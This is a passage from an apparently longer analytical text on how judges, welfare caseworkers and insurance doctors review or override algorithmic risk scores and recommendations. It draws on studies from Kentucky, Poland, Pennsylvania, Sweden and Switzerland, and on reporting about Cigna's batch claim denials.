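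The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which makes the effect of the recommendation harder to isolate. Officers and judges could previously leave the risk level out of the call. In calls where they had done so, the law introduced the prediction and the recommendation together. Albright estimates how often this happened using the lower cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same.

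| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Before the law, the label's effect at the lower cut-off was 7.9/9.9 of what it was afterwards, which suggests that judges were already using the label in about 80% of cases. If so, its full effect at the upper cut-off was at most 6.5/0.80, or about 8.1 points. The law extended the label to the other 20% of cases, which can account for at most a fifth of the 8.1 points, or 1.6 points. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

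This calculation treats every estimate as exact. The estimates from before the law come from few cases, so the real uncertainty is greater. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), put the increase near the cut-off at almost 50%. The paper was still under revision for a journal in December 2025, according to Albright's CV.

A simpler check, which avoids most of this arithmetic, is to look at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk points. Telling a judge that such a person is low risk adds no information, yet the share of lenient decisions in these cases also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

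Two other studies that Albright cites found something similar. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration officers released half as many people after their agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used mistakes in the calculation of sentencing guidelines and found that recommendations accidentally set too high or too low still affected the sentence. The sentencing study is closer to automation bias, because those recommendations were wrong by the guidelines' own rules. In Kentucky, following the recommendation was not necessarily an error, even if the judge would otherwise have set money bail.

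### Reputational cover

Albright compares two theories of why a recommendation might change a judge's decision. The usual theory is that it helps the judge predict what the defendant will do. But Kentucky's judges could already get the risk level, which determined the recommendation, so under this theory the law should have changed nothing. Her alternative is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a mistake.

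The alternative depends on only lenient mistakes being visible. Everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Kentucky's judges face election, so they have a reason to care about the difference.

In her model, judges care only about their reputations. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant released without money bail will offend or miss court, and *M* the cost to the judge if that happens. Let *q* be the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when:

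*pM* > *qD*

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *M* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 3. The judge's expected loss is 2 from leniency and 1.5 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature then recommends release, the judge can point to the law when something goes wrong, and *M* falls to 7. The expected loss from leniency drops to 1.4, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the defendant's risk has not changed.

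As the model predicts, leniency increased where the law recommended it and did not change for high-risk defendants. Albright also cites anecdotes that support the model. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Officials can also be blamed for departing from a risk assessment. After a man given low bail killed people, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

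The Kentucky results are good evidence against the theory that only predictions matter. They are weaker evidence for reputational cover, because Albright has no measure of how much blame the judges expected. Some judges may have complied because they thought the legislature should set bail policy. Others may have found it easier not to give a reason, although giving one took only two words on the telephone. Either explanation would produce the same pattern as reputational cover. In the abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website, Albright claims more loosely that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions" and does not mention liability.

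Pointing to a risk score also gives a judge little protection if the public thinks the score is unfair. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how criminal court judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores, notes that a score can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the officials who use it.

If judges follow the recommendation even partly to protect their reputations, some may be following advice they disagree with. Caseworkers who fear their supervisors could do the same. Changing who takes the blame might help with such reviewers, but making them look harder at the case would not.

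### Why white defendants benefited more

Defendants with the same score got the same recommendation, but white defendants benefited more. In the 2024 version of her paper, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get a lenient decision.

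Most of the racial gap arose because judges who saw many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, regardless of the defendant's race, and not because individual judges followed it for white defendants and overrode it for Black ones. When Albright allows the law's effect to vary by judge, the racial difference shrinks by 75% and is no longer statistically significant.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One judge sees 95 white and 5 Black defendants and becomes 20 points more lenient towards all of them. Another sees 60 white and 40 Black defendants and becomes 5 points more lenient towards all of them. Neither judge treats the races differently, yet across both courts, leniency rises by about 14 points for white defendants and about 7 for Black defendants.

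In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is over 30%. Albright estimates that judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded 4.1 points less to the recommendation. She speculates that judges in racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover, but she reports that the relationship is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for whether the county is rural. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar who studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), also traced the racial effect to differences between places.

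Officials who want to prevent such a gap would therefore need to compare how closely different courts follow the recommendation, which a state can do with records it already has. They would learn little from checking each judge for bias.

### Judges who override anyway

Other research suggests that judges are much less deferential. Stevenson found that the Kentucky law changed how judges set bail but led to only a few more releases, and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports a 13-point rise in releases without bail payments in the months after the state made risk assessment mandatory. But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools.

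These findings conflict less than they seem to. Albright counts decisions not to set money bail, while the brief counts people in jail. Dropping money bail doesn't reduce the number of people in jail if the defendant would have paid it and been released anyway. Her 15-point estimate is also an average over two years, so the effect could have shrunk during that time.

If lenient decisions rose from 31% to about 46% in cases with a recommendation, as her figures suggest, judges still overrode it more than half the time. An auditor who saw only that override rate might conclude that the recommendation had no influence, although it had raised lenient decisions by about half. Measuring its influence requires knowing what the judges would have decided without it.

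Judges differ widely elsewhere too. In the RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked at cases in which a tool recommended release. They found that 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from it often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, area and previous job helped predict how often he or she followed the tool, but the factors the researchers could observe left half of the variation unexplained.

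Judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. If both groups of judges saw similar defendants, the stricter judges were jailing many people for no measurable gain in safety. Anwar and colleagues also found smaller racial disparities where judges followed the recommendations more. This is compatible with the wider racial gap in Kentucky, which arose because some courts followed the recommendation much more than others.

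Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Her study, *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), attributes this more to how the courts are organised than to a general distrust of algorithms. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises other researchers for assuming, without evidence, that people rely on such tools uncritically. That criticism is fair for these judges, who could not show automation bias because they did not use the tool.

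*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, with high override rates. It also suggests that a sensible judge might not defer to the tools because their accuracy is limited. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court above one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. In a review of six pretrial tools, the scores ran from 0.64 to 0.73, which is better than chance but leaves a lot of room for a well-informed judge to improve on them.

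### Whether overrides make decisions better

Whether judges improve on the tools is a separate question. It is hard to answer because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. A strict judge will also see fewer crimes by released defendants simply because fewer are released, even if the judge is not good at telling who is dangerous.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) controls for differences in judges' strictness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 11 of those would have done so, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

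The judge jailed some of the algorithm's 80, so how they would have behaved on release is unknown. The court, in a large mid-Atlantic city, assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, strict judges released some and lenient judges released nearly all. The researchers used the change in failure rate from strict judges to lenient ones to estimate what the rate would be if a judge released everyone below that score. They repeated this for a range of scores wide enough to cover every judge's release rate.

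On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm did so in both accuracy and fairness, according to a later abstract from Angelova and colleagues.

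As far as Angelova and colleagues could tell, the best judges differed from the weak ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an institution could not have identified the best judges from their override rates. The two groups were also similar in age, politics and experience, although the best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

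In a survey, the better judges said they gave much more weight to mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to facts that predict a lot. They set money bail more often, which can free a dangerous person who has money and jail a harmless one who has none. The better judges were more likely to require treatment or counselling.

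After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges also jailed more people who looked low-risk, with no detectable improvement in outcomes. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as a failure to ignore an event that gives almost no information about the next case. Albright points out that it would also fit her theory, since a shocking crime makes any lenient mistake more damaging for a judge. The decisions alone don't show whether the judges misjudged the risk or feared bad publicity.

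These results depend on the estimates for people who stayed in jail, and on the assumption that judges should care only about missed court dates and new crimes. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues used other estimation methods and definitions of failure, and when they analyzed defendants separately by race, age and charge. But the study covers only one city, and results could be quite different in a court with a worse algorithm or better-informed judges.

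If the findings hold elsewhere, banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court could instead let only the best judges override, but identifying them requires many cases per judge, near-random assignment of cases and statistical work that courts do not normally do. Training may be more practical. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the few useful facts that the algorithm lacks, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. They have not tested whether judges who learn this make better decisions.

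## Welfare offices in Poland and Pennsylvania: when caseworkers overrule a score

Welfare caseworkers usually have a supervisor, a queue of people waiting and software that records what they do, whereas a bail judge can reject a recommendation without asking permission. How often caseworkers overrule algorithms still varies widely. Clerks in Polish job centres changed an algorithm's result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, while staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania rejected about a third of their tool's strongest warnings.

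### Three profiles in Polish job centres

Poland's job centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, could not afford to help everyone who registered. In 2014 the government therefore introduced an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, each with its own range of help. The researcher Jędrzej Niklas describes the system in *Poland*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decisions.

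The algorithm used 24 pieces of information about each person. The job centre collected eight of them at registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. Most of the others came from an interview at a computer. The clerk asked questions that sounded open-ended but had to choose each answer from a list. The list of main obstacles to returning to work had 22 options. According to Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, each piece of information was worth between 0 and 8 points, and the final score determined the profile.

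About 2% of people were in profile I, for those likely to find a job quickly. They needed little attention but could still get training vouchers or money to start a business. Profile II held 65% and received most of the resources. The remaining 33% were in profile III, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In theory they could apply for help, but in practice job centres offered them very little, so the line between profiles II and III mattered most.

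The government wanted the algorithm to advise clerks, who would have the final say, but the labour ministry also wanted job centres to decide cases more uniformly. These aims conflicted because decisions became less uniform each time a clerk overruled the algorithm.

After the software calculated a profile, the clerk could accept or refuse it. Early statistics suggest that clerks refused just under 1 in 100. Niklas also writes that the rules made a profile hard to change, and that the software's procedure for changing one did not match the law.

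### Why clerks rarely refused

Clerks mostly did not have time to consider each case in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision, so accepting the computer's profile may have protected them from blame, as Albright suggested algorithmic recommendations did for Kentucky's judges.

The clerks' opinion of the algorithm does not explain the low figure. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) likewise found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct its results. Some laboratory research attributes deference to people's belief that the machine is the better judge, but that explanation fits these clerks badly.

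Drawing on interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska trace the reluctance partly to policy, including its ambiguity and the electronic surveillance of clerks, and partly to working conditions and how local managers interpreted the policy. In many offices, clerks effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated the profile as only one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a preprint about the same algorithm, adds technology and professionalism to these influences. A clerk who sees working out what someone needs as part of the job presumably has more reason to question a profile than one who sees the interview as a form to fill in.

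All these explanations are plausible, but this kind of evidence cannot show how much each contributed. Finding out would have required an experiment that gave clerks in some offices more time, or protection from blame, and changed nothing in the others.

It is also unclear how many profiles the clerks should have refused. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The scoring rules treated women and men differently, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. This suggests that many results were doubtful. But clerks saw one person at a time, so even attentive ones might have missed much of a pattern spread across thousands of cases.

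### Overrides without a record

Clerks influenced the results more than the recorded overrides suggest. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe "invisible discretionary practices" by which clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Niklas reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected.

A clerk who thought that someone belonged in profile II could do this in the interview by choosing a different answer from the list of 22 obstacles. The software would then produce the profile the clerk wanted, the clerk would accept it, and the case would appear in the log as agreement. Nobody knows how often this happened, but suppose clerks openly refused 8 profiles in 1,000 and steered another 40 in this way. The recorded override rate would be 0.8%, although clerks had changed 4.8% of the results.

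Unemployed people also tried to game the interview. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, obtained the questions and scoring rules through freedom of information requests and a court case. This helped people understand their profiles and helped some get the ones they wanted.

To some extent, the workarounds let clerks keep using their own judgment under a bad system. But nobody recorded these overrides, so an auditor cannot review them or learn whether the clerks were right. The false answers also stay in the data, where they make it look as if clerks agree with the algorithm. And this kind of help probably goes to people who know what to ask for, or whom the clerk likes.

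The clerk's check mattered more because the law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the system had profiled them, challenge the profile or demand that a person intervene. Many still complained through administrative law. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have set out which data the system could use. The court did not decide whether a clerk with an "accept" button was an adequate safeguard. After the ruling, the government proposed a law to abolish profiling by December 2019.

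### A miscalculated risk score in Allegheny County

The child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county cannot investigate them all. An investigation is a heavy burden on a family that has done nothing wrong, but a child may die if the county fails to investigate. Hotline staff decide which calls to "screen in", or send for investigation.

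Child welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. For each child, one statistical model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home, and another the chance that someone will call about the child again. The tool converts both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and shows staff only the highest score across both models and all children in the call. If the highest removal score is 17 and the highest repeat-call score is 15, the screener sees 17.

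A removal score of 18 or more also triggers a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, the worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. Disagreeing with the score therefore takes extra effort at the top of the scale and almost none elsewhere.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating scores. Its live database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could look like a family with none. The county disclosed the fault and let researchers study it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the score staff saw with the one the tool should have shown. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later published an extended *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which uses stronger statistical methods.

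The longer analysis covers 10,946 calls from August 2016 to December 2017. By its counts, the score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in only 22%. Most of the errors were small, but they had a large effect on the flags:

| | Flag appeared | No flag appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Flag should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
| Flag should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

Of the calls that the tool's model would have flagged with the right data, fewer than a third had a flag. Even with the right data, the model could still be wrong about the child.

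No ethics board would let researchers show wrong scores to child-protection hotline staff, so the fault gave them a rare natural experiment, an event outside their control that changed what staff saw in some cases. If staff simply followed the number, they would investigate calls with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was.

### Did staff follow wrong scores less often?

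Staff took the tool into account. After the launch, they investigated 77% of the calls that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. The investigations also became somewhat more productive. The share that led to services for the family rose from 14% to 17%, and the share linked to an earlier case, which the county then reopened, rose from 11% to 16%.

Staff did not follow the score blindly. In a 2020 study, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Staff investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score was lower than it should have been, and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families in the first group received services, compared with 15% in the second.

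Staff also overrode wrong flags more often than flags in general. They declined to investigate 43% of wrongly flagged calls, compared with 34% of all flagged calls, each time with a supervisor's approval. This second result is much weaker than the first because the later analysis found only 41 wrong flags, so the 43% could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

A harder problem is that the fault affected some families more than others. A false zero changes nothing for a family with no history, so the scores that were too low probably belonged disproportionately to families with long records. Staff might have investigated these families because their situations sounded serious, without suspecting that the score was wrong.

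Fogliato and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing calls with the same correct score, adjusting for the worker, month and type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were still about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. Those investigations also had almost 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families were evidently at greater risk than even the correct score indicated, and staff were right to investigate them.

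So staff were making good use of information beyond the score. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered that the scores were wrong if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not. Staff made up for hundreds of bad scores, one call at a time, without anybody realising that the tool was broken. If the county had regularly reviewed the low-scoring calls that staff chose to investigate, it might have found the fault sooner.

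The later analysis is less reassuring about commission errors. Wrongly flagged calls were more likely to lead to an investigation than similar calls without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence is weak. It is compatible with the earlier finding that staff rejected wrong flags more often, since workers can be better than chance at spotting a bad flag and still investigate some families only because a flag appeared.

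Staff avoided omission errors in particular. When a call deserved a flag, they were about equally likely to investigate whether or not the flag appeared. This is surprising because people in the flight simulator studies readily missed what the automation missed. One likely reason for the difference is that a low score at the hotline still comes with a telephone call that the worker has to decide about.

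### What made the errors possible to catch

The false zeros affected the tool's own queries, but staff could still see the family's correct history in the county's records, and they had the information from the call. Many had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the records without it. The researchers believe that all of this helped, as did having enough time to look. They are less sure whether the lack of explanations helped. A list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded staff that they no longer needed to check the records.

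Staff were also allowed to overrule the score. They needed a supervisor's approval only to screen out a flagged call, and supervisors evidently gave it often. The study looks back at a single office, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. Workers hired after the launch might do worse because they have never screened calls without a score, and Bainbridge's warning about fading skills would apply to them.

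Polish clerks also knew things that the algorithm did not, since they had just interviewed the person, but they had less time than the Pennsylvania caseworkers and more to fear from using what they knew. A mistake in Pennsylvania would become a scandal if a child died after a rejected call, while someone wrongly placed in profile III in Poland would get less help. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and comparing two offices cannot show which ones do.

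The fault was also one that people are well placed to catch. A worker who can see four earlier reports on the screen can tell that a low score is odd without being good at forecasting. Recognising that a properly calculated forecast is wrong is much harder, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people are not very reliable at judging which children are at risk. Overriding a correct flag is not always a mistake either, because the county never meant risk to be the only consideration. A recent investigation of the same family, for example, could be a good reason not to start another.

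### Racial disparity at the hotline

The longer analysis also compares calls involving at least one Black child with all other calls. To estimate what decisions the tool alone would have produced, the researchers assumed that the total number of investigations would stay the same and that the highest-scoring calls would be investigated.

| Share of calls investigated | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone (estimate) |
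|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Gap | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |

The tool left the racial gap in staff decisions unchanged, whereas in Kentucky the recommendation widened the racial gap in bail decisions. Staff followed the scores equally closely for both groups. The gap in their decisions was smaller than the tool's own because they also considered things other than the score.

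The pattern is similar for poverty. Staff using the tool investigated 58% of calls involving children from poorer neighbourhoods and 57% of other calls. If the tool alone had determined which calls were investigated, the rates would have been 65% and 54%.

Fogliato and colleagues present this as a benefit of keeping people in the process, but their figures do not establish that. The estimate for the tool alone uses the faulty scores that staff saw. At the same correct score, staff were also more likely to investigate a call involving a Black child, both before and after the launch. A smaller gap is an improvement only if the decisions behind it are at least as good. Investigation rates alone cannot show whether the tool's larger gap reflects real differences in risk or records that contain more reports about Black families for other reasons.

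### Swedish caseworkers and their algorithm

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, tested whether caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service improved on a working algorithm, which takes more than catching miscalculated scores. The algorithm uses 26 inputs to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within six months, then recommends either searching alone or joining a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it, meets the jobseeker remotely and makes the decision.

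How easily caseworkers could overrule the algorithm depended on the change they wanted to make. They had to record a reason for rejecting a recommendation of job-search assistance, the coaching programme, and the service strongly advised them against doing so. They needed a committee's approval to give someone that programme against the algorithm's advice. They could make other changes freely. They were also allowed to correct the inputs and run the algorithm again, and some Polish clerks may have quietly done something similar.

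Jobseekers choose a time for their meeting without knowing whom they will meet, so they are matched with caseworkers almost at random. Rambjer could therefore compare 892 caseworkers across 130,705 decisions from 2022. On average, the caseworkers departed from the algorithm in 13% of cases.

Whether overruling a score improves the decision depends on what the programmes are for. Suppose there is one place left. Anna has a 20% chance of finding work alone and 25% with the programme, while Björn's chances are 50% and 65%. Anna needs help more, but Björn would gain more from it. An algorithm that predicts only who will struggle alone would rank Anna first, even if its predictions were perfect. If the aim is to get more people into work, a caseworker could do better by recognising who would benefit most.

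On average, the caseworkers did worse than the algorithm on both counts. Rambjer measured how well they judged need by looking at the jobseekers they left to search alone, since a good judge of need would leave those who can manage. She estimated how the algorithm's choices would have turned out using a method that Angelova and colleagues developed for bail judges. The employment rate in this group was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Caseworkers who departed from the algorithm more often also had lower employment among all their jobseekers, which suggests they were not finding people like Björn either.

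Reviewers can evidently make a mediocre algorithm worse. The service put this one's accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification, and updated it in April 2023 because it performed poorly.

The caseworkers did have some ability to predict, however. Some turned down a programme on the recorded ground that the person was likely to find a job anyway, and those people did find work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims as well. They have to consider what the jobseeker wants, for example, which neither of her measures takes into account. She also had to infer many decisions from whether a programme began within three months, so some apparent departures may have been delays or later changes of plan.

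The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers reduced this imbalance by giving more places to people born in Sweden, but this lowered employment among the Swedish-born and did not change it among immigrants. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the smaller gap between groups looked like an advantage of human review.

### Effort and blame in Fribourg

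Caseworkers also decide how much effort to put into each person, and an algorithm can influence that decision without recommending anything. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analysed an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014. The caseworkers first estimated how long each person would be out of work. The software then showed them an algorithm's prediction for a randomly chosen half of the people.

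Caseworkers did more for people whom the algorithm expected to find work soon, although the canton had hoped they would do more for people facing long unemployment. Among people predicted to be unemployed for 90 days or less, showing caseworkers the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points and the share who found work within three months by about 7 points. There was no sign that these people ended up in worse-paid jobs. Caseworkers hardly changed their use of sanctions, training programmes or application targets.

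The caseworkers had little reason to take the prediction so seriously. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while their own estimates explained 3.3%.

Arni and Körtner attribute this to caseworkers' wish to avoid blame. If the algorithm predicts 60 days of unemployment and the person is still out of work after 200, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little. A long prediction gives the caseworker an excuse in advance. A short one exposes the caseworker to blame, whereas the recommendations in Kentucky may have protected judges from it.

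In a simple version of their model, *b* is the number of days the caseworker expects the person to be unemployed without extra effort, *p* is the algorithm's prediction, and *e* is the share of that time that extra effort can remove. Supervisors tolerate a duration of up to *κp*, where *κ* measures how forgiving they are. To avoid blame, the caseworker needs:

*b*(1 − *e*) ≤ *κp*, or *e* ≥ 1 − *κp*/*b*

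If *κ* is 1 and the caseworker expects 100 days of unemployment, a prediction of 80 days requires cutting the expected time by 20%, while a prediction of 150 days requires no extra effort. A prediction of 10 days would require a 90% cut, which may seem hopeless, so in a fuller version of the model the caseworker has little reason to try. This fits the finding that caseworkers responded most when they also expected a short spell.

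The prediction itself seems to have made the difference, rather than a simple preference for easy cases, because when caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with the people they expected to find work quickly. The evidence that blame was the reason is weaker. The model assumes that supervisors looked at the predictions when judging results, but the experiment did not measure whether they did or whether caseworkers worried about it.

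## Health insurance claims: doctors signing off denials in bulk

Former employees of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, describe a review process in which the doctors who signed denials had no patient file to consult. Caseworkers in Fribourg and Allegheny County, by contrast, could look into a case before deciding.

American insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment on the grounds that it was not "medically necessary". In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director, must review the claim first. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's medical directors were signing such refusals in batches.

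### How PxDx works

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It uses a list that pairs certain tests and treatments with the diagnoses Cigna thinks justify them. When a doctor bills for a vitamin D test, for example, software compares the diagnosis code on the bill with more than 200 acceptable codes. Cigna pays automatically if the code matches and sends the claim to a medical director if it doesn't. According to the former employees, the medical director then signs the refusal electronically, along with many others. One former Cigna doctor said signing off 50 claims took about ten seconds.

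Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, openly said the reason for it was the cost of reviewing claims. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, which can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them without looking at the claims. PxDx let Cigna deny such claims at little cost, also without looking at them.

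In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system. In a presentation that year, company officials estimated that adding the test to the list would result in more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. Fully reviewing each claim would have cost more than denying it saved, so the saving depended on denying claims without anyone reading the files.

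### What a doctor can read in 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims through the PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It attributes the average to internal company documents but does not explain how it was calculated. Because the doctors signed in batches, the average is probably the total time divided by the number of claims. At that rate, a batch of 50 would take a minute, and 300,000 claims would take 100 hours.

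A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on each claim clears 3,000 claims an hour. The table is based on a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| Time per claim | Claims per hour | Words the reviewer could read |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (the former doctor's account) | 18,000 | Less than 1 |
| 1.2 seconds (the reported average) | 3,000 | About 5 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 240 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 1,200 |

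One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At the average pace of about 1.2 seconds a claim, that would take about 40 hours. A doctor can read about five words in that time per claim, which might cover the name of a test and a diagnosis but not a patient's history. Spending five minutes on each claim would take about 10,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for some 30 doctors, so the existing staff could not have made up the difference by being more diligent.

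"Automation bias" is a poor description of what the former employees say happened, because these reviewers had almost no evidence to discount. Approval fatigue doesn't explain it either, since a well-rested doctor would have had just as little evidence.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna rejects this account and describes PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. It says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and applies after treatment, so no patient is denied care. The company says it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and doctors can resubmit refused claims with an updated diagnosis code. It also says doctors in its network should not bill patients for refused claims. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, published by Becker's, cites Cigna as saying that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no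 more than 50 at a time.

The timing does limit the harm, because patients who have already had a blood test can only lose money. The 94% figure is less relevant, because it describes claims that no doctor had to review. If the same share applied in 2022, the 300,000 refusals were 6% of about 5 million claims. The doctor's sign-off was supposed to protect the patients who made those claims, and paying the other claims does not show that the refusals were right. Cigna's reply also gives no alternative figure for how long its doctors spent on each claim.

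Cigna says that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms, a position it repeated in court (Cigna, 2025). The distinction makes little difference for review, because a fixed list can be wrong about a patient just as a statistical model can.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, had a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. His case shows that a second review doesn't guarantee a sensible decision, but it can't show how often PxDx was wrong. Appeals would not have shown that either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

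### Targets for speed

According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. This is a clear example of what the comparison with social media suggested, that institutions, like platforms, would measure what is easy to count. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. But rewarding speed also encourages denials if a doctor can sign 50 of them in seconds and has to open a file to approve a single claim.

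Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported a similar complaint about a different part of Cigna. Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about, said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. This is one doctor's account, but it suggests how productivity targets can cause deference. A reviewer may sign a refusal she thinks is wrong because correcting it takes time that her employer counts against her.

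### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The allegations against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concern a different kind of tool. The 1.2-second figure comes from the Cigna case, and the claim that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, though accounts sometimes merge the two cases.

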